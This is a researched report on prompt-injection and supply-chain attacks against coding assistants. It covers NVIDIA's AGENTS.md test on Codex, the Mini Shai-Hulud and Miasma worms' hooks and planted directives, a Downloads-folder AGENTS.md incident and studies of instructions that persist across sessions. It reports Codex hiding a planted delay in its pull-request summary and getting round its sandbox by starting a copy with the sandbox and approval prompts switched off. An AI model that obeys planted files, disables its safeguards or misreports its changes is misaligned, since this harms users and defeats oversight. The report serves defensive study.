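The summary did not mention the five-minute delay, but the delay was an ordinary line in the changed code, below a comment that would make most human reviewers suspicious. NVIDIA's claim that it went unnoticed is therefore true only of the summary. The planted file had also told Codex to ignore the user's request, and the modified program that NVIDIA prints still contains the old greeting, which a developer who ran it would have seen after the delay. A real attacker would probably let the assistant do the requested work as well.

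The planted AGENTS.md hadn't been added to Git, the system that records a project's history. A pull request shows only committed changes, so a reviewer could have seen the delay but not the file that caused it. If Codex discarded the environment after the task, the file would disappear too, but the library could write it again in the next environment.

NVIDIA reports one demonstration, gives no success rate, and doesn't explain how Codex read a file that appeared during a task. According to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex gathers its instruction files when it starts. The model may have opened the file on its own, or Codex may have worked differently in mid-2025.

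### OpenAI's reply

NVIDIA sent its report to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 24 July, OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary compromised package and whether a developer would see the change when comparing the old and new code. NVIDIA answered on 28 July that attackers could use AI to adapt their changes, and that manual code review has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and said it planned no changes. These dates come from NVIDIA, which calls OpenAI's conclusion "a fair assessment" because the attacker must already be able to run code.

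The test gives little reason to disagree, because the library could have paused for five minutes every time the program called it, without involving Codex. It could also have read files or tampered with the build.

The AGENTS.md file gave the attacker one advantage by getting the delay into the developer's own source code, where it would stay if the developer merged the change and later removed the library. NVIDIA's test ended at the pull request, so it didn't cover what happens to a planted change or file after the package that caused it is removed.

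### How Mini Shai-Hulud spread

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one victim to the next. The original Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the worm stole a developer's credentials for publishing packages, found every package those credentials could change, and published infected versions of them. Anyone who installed an infected version could become the next victim.

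Mini Shai-Hulud is a later series of attacks claimed by a group called TeamPCP. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) dates the start to 29 April 2026, based on information from the security firm Socket. StepSecurity confirmed four infected packages in the first wave. In all four, a script that npm runs automatically during installation started a program that stole credentials.

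On 11 May, the worm reached TanStack, a popular family of web development tools. In its own review, TanStack counted 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attackers had interfered with TanStack's automatic release process rather than stealing a maintainer's password, so the malicious versions came with valid records of where they had been built. The wave then hit packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and others. Snyk (2026) counted 373 malicious versions of 169 packages across the wave.

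A larger wave followed on 19 May. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 639 compromised versions of 323 packages in about an hour. The main target was antv, a group of charting libraries. Microsoft (2026) traces the antv attack to a compromised maintainer account.

By then, it had become harder to tell who was responsible, because what seemed to be the worm's complete source code had appeared on GitHub on 12 May. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-hulud Goes Open Source* (2026), a note with the code invited readers to add their own keys and servers. Researchers consider Miasma, a worm that spread from late May, to be a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud. Dataminr (2026) attributes the compromise of 32 Red Hat packages and 57 other npm packages to Miasma, and reports that Miasma's code was also published on 9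 June, by an unknown person.

The attacks continued into September. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions on 28 August. In September, the security firm Aikido found an already documented version of the worm in four new npm releases (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). In *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, Trent (2026) counts Mini Shai-Hulud among several campaigns that made such worms common that year.

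These figures count packages and versions. TechRadar points out that the number of people who installed them is unknown. Most of the counts come from firms that sell protection against such attacks, but some victims have published their own accounts. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the worm reached two employees' devices and took credentials from a few internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and told all users of its Mac apps to update. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and reports no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

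### What the worm changed in assistants' files

Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026), published on 21 July, describes a part of the worm that searches the developer's home folder for the configuration files of named assistants. They include Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Codex, Cline and Aider. What the worm does next depends on the kind of file it finds:

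- **Settings files.** For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the worm adds a hook that starts the malicious program at the beginning of every session. It first reads the existing settings and then appends its own entry, so the developer's other hooks continue to work and no broken tool draws attention to the change.
- **Instruction files.** In the older Cursor format, Windsurf's rules file and Copilot's `copilot-instructions.md`, the worm writes a directive to run the same program in the background without telling the user.
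- **A new Cursor rule.** The worm creates an `.mdc` file with `alwaysApply: true` and the glob `**/*`, so that its directive loads in every chat in the project.

The glob in that rule is redundant because Cursor gives `alwaysApply: true` precedence over it. If someone changed that setting to false, the glob would still load the rule whenever any project file was in the context, which is nearly always the case in coding work. The attacker may have intended the glob as a fallback or may have just filled in every field.

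Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* also describes the combination of hooks and plain-language directives that Tenable reports, though both companies sell security products. Phoenix names 13 assistants, while Dataminr counts 15. Cursor and Windsurf may account for the difference, since a list by Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, has the same 13 products plus those two.

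These lists show what the worm's code was written to attack. They don't show that the attack worked on every product, and Tenable doesn't describe a session in which an assistant obeyed the directives. Tenable treats Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma together, but Dataminr calls the 15 targets an escalation from Mini Shai-Hulud, which suggests that the longer list came with Miasma.

Snyk dates the first use of Claude Code's settings to the earlier wave of 29 April and calls it the first persistence of this kind in a coding assistant. That may be true of hooks, but not of configuration changes in general, because an earlier worm had already altered assistants' configurations. In February, Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) described 19 packages that imitated popular tools, including Claude Code. The packages connected Claude Code,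 Cursor and other assistants to a tool server the attacker controlled, which could feed hidden instructions to the model.

### What a hook achieves and what a directive achieves

Miasma left copies of its files in public repositories. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* goes through a malicious commit to mantine-datatable, a component for showing tables on web pages. The commit touched six files. One was a 4.3 MB script that stole credentials, and the other five each provided a different way to start it.

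| File | What starts the script | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code settings file | A hook at the start of a session | The user refuses to trust the folder |
| Gemini CLI settings file | A hook at the start of a session | The user refuses to trust the folder, or heeds a new warning when the hook's command changes |
| Cursor rule | The model follows the directive | The model declines to run it |
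| VS Code task file | The user opens the folder | The user refuses to trust the folder |
| `package.json` | The user runs the project's tests | No check by the program |

Once the user trusts the folder, Claude Code runs the hook in every later session without asking again. Since version 2.1.0, it has done so without printing anything. According to SafeDep, the user isn't asked whether to trust the folder if the malicious commit arrives in one they trusted earlier, or if Claude Code runs without an interactive session, as it does in automated jobs.

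Pillar Security gives a more alarming account in *Your agents answer to Hades*, which says that the session-start hook runs before anyone can say no (Fogel, 2026). It's true that Claude Code doesn't ask for approval of the individual command, but in a folder that is new to the user, it first asks whether to trust the folder. Fogel thinks the weak point there is that people habitually accept such prompts for repositories inside their own company. The habit is understandable, because the worm used credentials stolen from a trustworthy colleague.

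The Cursor rule works only if the model follows it. The rule presents the script as a required step in project setup, and similar wording made AIShellJack's directives succeed so often in 2025. None of these accounts measures how often Cursor followed the rule, and a current model might refuse nearly every time. An always-on rule still gives the attacker many attempts, though a hook in a trusted folder needs only one session.

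A session-start hook can also pass instructions to the model, because Claude Code adds the hook's printed output to the model's context. Fogel considers this much less reliable than the command itself. Claude Code labels such text, and the model may report a suspicious instruction to the user instead of following it. An attacker whose command is already running also has less need to persuade the model.

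A hook is therefore the better tool for stealing passwords. A directive can be more useful when the attacker wants a change that fits the project, such as a weaker login check. A hook can start a script that edits source code, but the script's writer would have to foresee how each project is organised, while a directive can leave that to the model. NVIDIA's test didn't try leaving it to the model. The planted file dictated the exact line to add and where to put it, so a script could have made the same edit. The model did help hide the change, because Codex submitted the delay in its own pull request with a summary that didn't mention it.

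Directives also reach products that never execute the file that contains them. Vaughan makes this point about Codex, which passes AGENTS.md to the model as plain language and doesn't run it. That protects Codex users from the hook version of the attack, but NVIDIA got its result with this kind of plain text.

Tenable found a long comment in the worm's code containing requests for information about weapons of mass destruction. Tenable believes the comment is meant to make security scanners that use a language model refuse to analyse the file. The comment in NVIDIA's test was also written to influence a model, in that case the one that would report on the change.

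### After the package is gone

Uninstalling an infected package removes the copy of the worm that came with it, but Akamai notes that the hooks for Claude Code and the tasks for VS Code remain. According to Tenable, the hook starts a copy of the worm in another folder of the developer's home directory, so the command still works after the package is gone.

The worm can also spread beyond the victim's machine. OpenSourceMalware found that Mini Shai-Hulud goes through every repository that the victim's GitHub account can reach and writes a VS Code task into as many as fifty branches, or parallel versions, of each. It also adds a settings file with a hook for Claude Code to these branches. A colleague who downloads one of the branches, opens it and trusts the folder runs the worm without having installed the infected package. If the colleague has access to other repositories, the worm can spread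 to those too.

Ionut-Cristian Florescu, the maintainer of mantine-datatable, reports in *The Bot That Never Was* (2026) that the worm changed five of his repositories within 49 seconds on the night of 3 June. The worm disguised each commit as a routine update by GitHub's own automation. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* confirms the 49-second span and reports an identical script in all five repositories.

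Florescu had already erased both of his laptops and reinstalled everything in mid-May, after hearing that Shai-Hulud was spreading again. This didn't help, because the attacker was using a GitHub access token from 17 January. A token is a credential that lets a program act for the user, and GitHub still accepted this one after the machine it came from had been wiped. Florescu (2026), in *Miasma worm, Part 2*, explains that GitHub's logs confirmed this. He suspects that an infected TanStack package stole the token, but he has no proof.

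Florescu's npm credentials had expired, so no infected version of his own packages appeared on npm. Removing a package from the registry therefore could not have stopped this part of the attack, because the infected code was in his source repositories. He couldn't clean them for four days because GitHub had suspended his account.

When Florescu regained access, he found a second set of malicious commits. Each repository had one on a side branch, under his own name with a false date, in one case as early as November 2023. Someone looking for recent changes by an unfamiliar author would have missed all of them. Florescu advises searching every branch for the malicious script itself.

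SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that a repeat search on 11 June, eight days after the attack on Florescu, still found the script in 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts. It was on 665 branches, about five per repository. Most of the repositories that had been cleaned were supported by a security team. According to Florescu, GitHub disabled 73 infected Microsoft repositories in under two minutes on 5 June, while his own remained available.

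Each step of the cleanup deals with a different part of the problem:

| Step | What it removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstall the package | The package's copy of the worm | Hooks, directives and the second copy in the home folder |
| Erase and reinstall the machine | Everything the worm left there | Stolen tokens that still work, and files in shared repositories |
| Revoke the stolen tokens | The attacker's access through those tokens | Files already committed |
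| Clean the main branch | The copy most people download | Copies on other branches, in forks and on colleagues' machines |

Some versions of the worm install a program that deletes the user's home folder when it detects that the stolen token no longer works. Fogel therefore recommends disconnecting the machine from the network and removing that program before revoking the token.

### How well OpenAI's reply holds up

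The worm supports OpenAI's reply in one respect, because the attacker doesn't need the assistant on a machine where an infected package runs. The worm stole credentials directly, and Fogel describes background services that keep it running whether or not anyone starts a coding session. Two of the five launchers in Florescu's repositories, the VS Code task and the test script, also don't involve an assistant. OpenAI's own infection in May is consistent with this. OpenAI's statement mentions no changes to assistants' files, and the credential theft alone was serious enough that the company replaced its certificates.

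The reply is weaker about what happens later, because it compares the two attacks at the moment the malicious package runs, when they are about equally dangerous. After the package is gone, a rewritten instruction file can still influence people who never installed the package. Suppose a developer installs a malicious package that writes an AGENTS.md, runs ten sessions that day, and removes the package in the evening. If the file has been committed by then and stays for eight working days, and five colleagues each run ten sessions a day in the project, it can load in 400 further sessions.

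An ordinary malicious package could also have effects that outlast it by adding harmful code to the repository, but using the instruction file gives the attacker an advantage when the team investigates. Tools that check a project's dependencies look for known bad packages, and SafeDep notes that they don't cover the files that configure editors and assistants. The team could remove the package and get a clean result while the directive is still in the project.

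The worm is only indirect evidence about Codex, because its most reliable method was the hook, whereas OpenAI was replying to a report about text in an AGENTS.md. None of these accounts records Codex obeying a directive from the worm. NVIDIA showed that Codex would follow a file written by a package, and the worm showed that attackers will commit such files to shared repositories, but nobody has yet documented a real attack in which both happened.

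OpenAI had also asked NVIDIA whether the developer would see the change. If the file is committed, the developer can in principle see it, since Git records every line. In Florescu's case, that record didn't lead to a review. The attacker used Florescu's token to write directly to the main branches, and the commit on each side branch looked like one of Florescu's old commits.

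## An AGENTS.md file planted in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, the firm Forever Security reported that it had stopped a coding assistant from installing malware on a customer's computer. The assistant was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where browsers save files from the web. Forever's report, unlike those on Mini Shai-Hulud, describes an assistant obeying a planted instruction outside a test.

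### The file on the customer's machine

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, begins with an alert about function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. Blocking such a package is routine, but the researchers looked further because the instruction to install it came from the Downloads folder rather than from a repository or another package.

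*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) traces the package to MALFEX, a campaign that the security firms CloudSEK and Checkmarx had documented. The campaign had gone unnoticed for about two years. By 26 October, npm listed only a placeholder under the package's name.

The AGENTS.md file was 13 KB long, or roughly 2,000 words, and read like a set of engineering guidelines, with the malicious part near the end. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the length and dull tone helped the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Many ordinary projects have longer instructions, so the length alone wouldn't make a reader suspicious.

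It is less clear how much damage the package would have done. The file relied on a tool that exists only on macOS, but David says the campaign's malware targets Windows. Forever blocked the installation before any code ran.

The firm Forever is the only source for the incident. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, which makes its report partly an advertisement, and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

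### How the file may have arrived

Nobody at the customer had put the file there, and Forever couldn't determine where it came from. The firm thinks a website saved it. A web page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Forever built a page that does this when the visitor leaves.

That demonstration shows that a website can deliver the file, but it doesn't establish that the attacker used one. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes the website as the researchers' assumption. The file could also have come from an archive the user unpacked or from another program on the machine.

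The download is slightly less silent than Forever suggests. According to David, the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file without asking by default, but show a notification. Brave asked for approval first. A notification helps only if someone is looking at the screen. Forever points out that coding assistants increasingly browse the web on their own, and about a quarter of the assistant sessions in its data open a real browser. An assistant could therefore download the file that later misleads it.

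The attack also works only if someone starts an assistant in Downloads, perhaps to sort the folder or work on a file that has just arrived. About half of Forever's customers have done so, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code started there more than 1,300 times. Forever's customers are companies, so it could have been only one employee at each. Without the total number of sessions, the 1,300 starts don't show whether the habit is common.

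Claude Code is somewhat more exposed because it also searches the folders above the one where it starts. Cornelißen warns that a file in Downloads can therefore affect a session in a subfolder. A developer who unpacks a project in Downloads and opens it there could load the planted file along with the project.

### What Forever tested

Forever ran the attacker's file with the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Most of its tests used a harmless stand-in that opened the calculator. The user started Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it a task, which could be anything. Before beginning, Codex edited its own settings to add a tool server, a helper program that gives the model extra tools. The command for starting this server installed the package.

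Codex's sandbox, which restricts what its commands can do, blocked network access. Codex got around this by starting a second copy of itself with the sandbox and the approval prompts switched off. David says the planted file contained instructions to do this, while Cornelißen quotes Forever as saying that the model wrote the setting itself. Both can be true, since the model would have had to write the setting even if it was following the file's instructions.

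To see whether the problem went beyond Codex, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file for Claude Code. The file claimed that a settings change would connect Claude Code to a company's internal gateway. The change instead sent Claude Code's requests, along with the token that keeps the user logged in, to a server the researchers controlled. They then used a captured token to access the account on Anthropic's real service.

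| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The attacker's AGENTS.md | A CLAUDE.md written by Forever |
| What the assistant changed | Settings for the whole computer | Settings for one folder |
| Success rate | Over 90% for running the package or its stand-in | About 50% for the settings change |
| Code run in the same session | Included in the rate above | About 20% |

Clubic and Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) apply the 50% figure to the whole attack on Claude Code, including running the attacker's code. Help Net Security and Cornelißen separate the two steps, and the lower figure applies to the second. To run code in the same session, the researchers had to get Claude Code to start a helper assistant that immediately connected through their server.

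The coverage by Help Net Security, Cornelißen, Clubic and Mynavi News does not include the number of runs, product versions or model names. The number of runs matters because ten successes in eleven attempts would be "more than 90%", but the true rate could then be as low as 59% at the 95% confidence level. With 95 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate would be at least 89% at the same confidence level.

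The permission settings are also unclear. Claude Code normally asks a person before it makes a change like the one in the test, and it often refuses changes that look wrong. The 50% success rate is more serious if Claude Code made the change without asking than if a researcher approved it, because an attack that needs approval depends on a careless user.

The two rates can't show that Codex is less safe than Claude Code, because the files and goals differed. Forever found Claude Code much harder to fool, but it compared an attacker's finished work with its own attempt. The Codex result still matters because a long, calmly worded document apparently worked nearly every time in late 2026, without the emphatic wording that AIShellJack's directives needed.

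### From one folder to every project

Codex would load the planted AGENTS.md only in sessions started in Downloads. But the changed settings are in a file in the user's home folder that Codex reads each time it starts, whatever the project. Every later Codex session on the computer therefore starts the attacker's tool server, even in projects that contain no malicious file.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who runs 50 sessions a week, runs only the first in Downloads. A directive that acts only while it is loaded has one chance to work. If Codex obeys a directive to change the computer-wide settings, the change also affects the other 49 sessions. At a 90% success rate, the directive affects an average of 44 further sessions. Even at 10%, the average is about five.

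As with the CurXecute flaw in Cursor, the model has to follow the attacker's instructions only once. A developer who notices something odd in another project has no reason to look in Downloads, and deleting the AGENTS.md there wouldn't undo the change.

The setting in the Claude Code test was narrower and applied only to later sessions in the same folder, but the stolen token was not tied to a folder. Forever therefore advises anyone who finds such a file to remove the setting and replace the login token, and to treat any computer on which function-color was installed as compromised.

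### What the user approves

Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder the user has trusted. According to Help Net Security, Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. If someone let Codex sort invoices in that folder in September, that trust also covers an AGENTS.md file that arrives in October.

The dialogs say little about what approval covers. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Adversa AI on four assistants that run in a terminal. In each of them, a project can define tool servers, which start with the user's full access once the user trusts the folder. The firm's example needs only two small settings files, one that defines the server and one that approves it in advance. The dialogs prepare the user for this to different degrees:

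- **Claude Code** asks whether the user created the project or trusts it. An older version warned that the project could run code and let the user trust the folder with its tool servers switched off. Anthropic removed that option.
- **Gemini CLI** lists the servers by name, so a careful user has something to check.
- **Cursor's command-line program** mentions tool servers only in general terms.
- **Copilot's command-line program** asks about trust without mentioning them.

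All four dialogs default to "yes", so pressing Enter is enough to accept. A developer who has just downloaded a project to read it may think the question is about reading. Whether to say yes depends on what the project's settings will start, which most of the dialogs don't show.

Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a February 2026 report that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all carried a user's approval of a folder over to every later session. Anthropic and OpenAI classed the report as informational, Google declined to fix the issue, and none of the three released a change in response.

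Lasting approval spares developers from answering the same question many times a week, but it is risky because a project's files change whenever the developer fetches colleagues' work. For example, anyone who had already trusted a copy of Florescu's repositories would have received Miasma's files under the old approval.

The Downloads folder is harder to trust than a repository, where a team may review each change. Files from strangers routinely arrive in Downloads without review, and the user rarely has a clear idea of what the folder contains. A user who approves the folder in effect approves whatever the browser saves there next.

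### Code that runs before the first request

The AGENTS.md attack begins when the user gives the assistant a task, but some attacks in a trusted folder start earlier. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) looked for ways a project could run code after the user had trusted it but before the user had typed anything. The researchers avoided hooks because developers already know to look for them. In Codex, a tool server defined in the project's settings started as soon as the project opened. Claude Code runs Git at startup to collect information about the project, and a project setting made it run a file from the repository instead. Neither method needed a response from the model or the user's approval of a command.

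Two older flaws in Claude Code had worked even before the user trusted the folder. Check Point Research, part of a security company, found both. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* describes the problems and says they have been fixed:

- **CVE-2025-59536** allowed a project's files to start commands before the developer had seen a warning. One route was a tool server that the project defined.
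- **CVE-2026-21852** allowed a project to route Claude Code's traffic through an attacker's server, which could capture login credentials and keys.

The second flaw had much the same effect as Forever's test. The flaw let an attacker's setting that came with the project take effect without the user's consent, whereas in the test the folder was in use and the model wrote the setting itself. Anthropic fixed the flaw, but Forever says there is nothing to patch in the case shown by the test. The companies fairly consistently treat code that runs before approval as a flaw and code that runs after approval as the user's decision.

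### Trust in a folder or in a file

Forever accepts that line for the Downloads case. The researchers argue that an assistant that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is doing what its makers built it to do, just as a browser works correctly when it displays a fraudulent page. Cornelißen found no statement on the case from OpenAI or Anthropic. Under this view, users should take the simple precaution of starting assistants only in projects they know and moving a downloaded file to an empty folder before asking an assistant to work on it.

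A good argument for keeping the current design is that the program can't determine whether a user wants the instructions in a file, and projects depend on these files loading without extra steps.

But the comparison with browsers also supports the opposing view. Browsers display fraudulent pages, yet their makers still added warnings for known ones. A product can work as designed and still expose its users to a foreseeable mistake through that design.

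In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Weizman says that the folder trust prompt gives no protection, because an assistant is unusable in a folder the user hasn't trusted and so everyone clicks "Trust". He was discussing a different problem, which let a file opened in an assistant's built-in browser read the rest of the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft had declined Forever's reports on it, citing the trust prompt. But Anthropic accepted a report from another firm, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. If the two reports described the same flaw, Anthropic hasn't settled what a user's approval covers.

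Declining the prompt does keep the project's settings from loading, so "no protection" is too strong. Weizman's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the decision users have to make. They must judge a whole folder, including files that don't exist yet, when they know only why they opened it today.

One alternative is to tie trust to a file's content, as Codex already does for hooks. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex has computed a hash of each hook's definition since version 0.129.0, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. The same check on instruction files would have made Codex stop when the new AGENTS.md appeared in Downloads.

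The user would then have had to judge 2,000 words of plausible engineering advice. An unexpected prompt in Downloads might be warning enough, because most people don't keep an AGENTS.md there. In an active project, legitimate edits would trigger the same prompt, and users could learn to dismiss it. A hash also detects changes only in the text it is computed from. Datadog notes that Codex's check doesn't cover the scripts a hook starts. Similarly, an approved AGENTS.md could refer to a web page that changes later, as AIR's test skill did.

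An assistant could instead decide whether to trust a file based on where it came from. Windows and macOS can label files that a browser has downloaded, and they use the label to decide whether to warn the user before a program runs. Forever points out that text files don't get this protection, because the operating system doesn't run them. The assistant could check the label itself and treat a downloaded AGENTS.md as ordinary data until the user says otherwise. This would interrupt few people, since instruction files rarely reach a project through a browser.

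A check on origin would do little against Mini Shai-Hulud, because Git doesn't add the browser's label to the files it fetches.

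## How planted instructions survive from one session to the next

A new session starts without the last one's context, so a planted instruction survives only if it is in a file that a later session loads. Several studies from 2026 followed planted text across sessions, and one also tested whether an assistant could repair the damage.

### Write, load and act

For a directive to survive, its text has to reach a file that outlasts the session. A later session then has to load the file, and the assistant has to act on what it loads. The chance that the directive takes effect in one later session is

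P = w × l × a

where w is the chance that the text gets written, l is the chance that a later session loads it once it is there, and a is the chance that the assistant acts on it once it has loaded.

In a hypothetical case, the text gets into a file half the time (w = 0.5), and the assistant acts on it in 40% of the sessions that load it (a = 0.4). If the program loads the file automatically, l is 1.0 and the chance is 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the assistant opens the file in only 30% of sessions, l is 0.3 and the chance falls to 0.06.

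The write has to succeed only once, but loading and acting get a new chance in every session. Over n independent sessions, the chance of at least one success is

w × (1 − (1 − l × a)ⁿ)

After ten sessions, the attacker's calculated chance of success is 0.50 with the file that loads automatically and 0.36 with the other. Automatic loading more than triples that chance in the first session, but the advantage shrinks over later sessions, so a poisoned file that the assistant seldom reads is still worth cleaning. Neither figure can exceed 0.5, the chance that the text was written to the file, so write protection is also worthwhile.

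### Getting text into a durable file

The studies disagree most about the write step. *Bad Memory* first tried to make Claude Code and Codex change their own memory files by exposing the assistants to untrusted outside content. This rarely worked, so for its main experiment it planted the directives directly.

*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports far more success with two general-purpose assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes. The team wrote 310 cases set in coding and science, office work and daily life. In each case, the assistant encounters the attacker's content during an ordinary task, then gets a harmless request in a later session, where the stored content could do damage. The team ran every case once on each of 24 combinations of assistant, memory system and model. On average, the malicious content ended up in memory in 84.2% of cases.

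In the team's introductory example, a document from a supplier contains a payment procedure that is valid until 30 June. The assistant saves the procedure as a supplier preference without the end date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. Nothing in the document looks like an attack, so a model has little reason not to save the procedure.

This kind of plausible content probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. The products also differ, and some of the MemSecBench cases put the attacker's content in a chat message, which an assistant has more reason to trust than a web page.

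Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined 12 assistants, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They identified where each program gets the text it puts in the model's context, and confirmed 282 of these places by inserting random markers and checking what the program sent to the model. They also listed 1,761 routes by which text could move from one of these places to another that the model trusts more or that reaches more sessions.

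They tested each route in two rounds. In the first, they put a harmless instruction in the starting place and ran the assistant to see whether it copied the instruction to the destination. In the second, they deleted the original and started a new session with an unrelated request, such as summarising the project, to see whether the assistant acted on the copy. With GPT-5.5, the assistant copied the instruction on 1,315 routes (75%) and acted on the copy on 1,034 (59%). Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 acted on the copy on 31 of its 51 routes.

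These are shares of routes, so they aren't a substitute for w, and an attacker needs only one route that works. The test instructions were also easy to obey, since they asked for things like a special tag in the reply and explained how to format the copy. Still, the copy kept working after the original was gone, which makes cleanup harder. The makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions meant to reduce the problem.

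### What a later session loads

Text can gain authority when an assistant saves it. Models give the most authority to the program's system instructions, less to the user's messages, and still less to tool output, such as the text of a web page. If the assistant copies text from a web page into a project's instruction file, the next session loads it with more authority. Li, Cui and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code give these files the same authority as user messages, while six other products, including Cline and OpenCode, give them the same authority as system instructions.

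In some coding assistants, a planted line can take effect in the same session in which it was written. Cline reloads its memory files every time it calls the model. Gemini CLI reloads a project's GEMINI.md files whenever it saves something to memory, and gives their contents the same authority as user text. Codex, by contrast, normally reads a changed instruction file only when it next starts.

*Bad Memory* compared three kinds of file in an invented developer's workspace:

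- **An automatically loaded instruction file**, which was CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex. It contained a directive to add code that would print the user's private login key.
- **A referenced knowledge file** with the developer's programming preferences. The instruction file told the assistant to read it, but the assistant could fail to do so. It contained a directive to install an outdated package with known security flaws.
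- **A behaviour file** with general rules for how the assistant should work, which also loaded only if the assistant opened it. It contained a directive to recommend a particular credit card.

All three directives worked on at least two of the four models. The experiment can't show how much automatic loading contributed, because each kind of file had a different directive. The directive in the instruction file was also the most obviously malicious, so models had the most reason to refuse it.

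An assistant can also raise l by reorganizing instructions. In one example, GPT-5.2 moved the requirement for an outdated package from the knowledge file to AGENTS.md and left the installation to the user. The experiment counted this as a failed attack, but the requirement was now in a file that loads in every session, where a model more willing to install the package could find it.

### Whether the assistant acts on it

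*Bad Memory* tracked the directives over sequences of three sessions, with ten sequences for each combination of model and directive. The directive had a chance to work in the first and third sessions. The second was an unrelated task in which the assistant might rewrite its files. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in the first and third sessions, then the share of sequences in which the directive was still in the memory files at the end.

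| Model | Print a login key | Install an outdated package | Recommend a credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60%, then 100%; 100% remained | 80%, then 10%; 100% remained | 10%, then 0%; 60% remained |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, then 0%; 100% remained | 70%, then 90%; 100% remained | 0%, then 0%; 90% remained |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, then 0%; 0% remained | 0%, then 0%; 100% remained | 40%, then 20%; 50% remained |
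| GPT-5.5 | 0%, then 0%; 20% remained | 80%, then 10%; 100% remained | 100%, then 90%; 100% remained |

A falling rate doesn't always mean that the assistant became more careful. Haiku and GPT-5.5 mostly skipped the installation in the third session because the attack had already succeeded and the outdated package was in place.

Haiku followed the login-key directive more often in the third session, apparently because the first session had left key-printing code in a source file. That code already did what the directive asked, which made the request look like normal practice in the project. Some of the rise may be chance, since Haiku had followed the same directive in eight of ten trials in a separate single-session test. The explanation is still plausible, and if it is right, a directive can leave behind code that makes the next session more likely to obey.

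MemSecBench measured every step on the same cases, so its results can be fitted to the chain:

| Stage | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The assistant wrote something to memory | 91.1% |
| The malicious content was in what it stored | 84.2% |
| A later session retrieved that content | 76.1% |
| The content influenced what the assistant did | 53.7% |
| The harmful result occurred | 50.3% |

Dividing the figure for each stage by the one before it gives roughly w = 0.84, l = 0.90 and a = 0.66, counting an act only when the harmful result occurred. The most common failure, in about 45% of the failed attacks, was that the assistant retrieved the content but didn't use it. The overall success rate ranged from 33.9% to 64.5% across the 24 set-up combinations.

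DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three language models under test, also judged nearly all of these stages. It agreed with two human reviewers on about 91% of a sample of 500 records, so differences of a few percentage points between set-ups mean little.

### Refusing a directive without removing it

In the *Bad Memory* tests, Opus 4.7 never printed the login key, but the instruction to print it was still in CLAUDE.md at the end of all ten sequences. Opus recognised the credit card rule as a likely prompt injection, ignored it, told the user which lines were suspicious and offered to delete them. Opus itself deleted the rule in only one of ten sequences.

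The refusal protects only the session in which it happens. A developer close to a usage limit may switch to a cheaper model, and Haiku followed the login key directive most of the time. A test that reports only attack success would show Opus as safe here, even though the directive is still there for the next model to read.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 usually deleted the login key directive and wrote a security rule in its place. Haiku and GPT-5.2 sometimes did the same with the credit card rule. An instruction in the workspace's behaviour file encouraged this by directing the assistant to maintain these files on its own, without asking first. Assistants may delete less in projects without that instruction.

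It is unclear whether assistants should delete more instructions. An assistant that deletes them on its own judgement can remove a legitimate one, and an attacker might persuade it to remove a security rule. Asking the user is a reasonable compromise if the user reads the question, but in an automated job nobody reads it, so the planted instruction stays.

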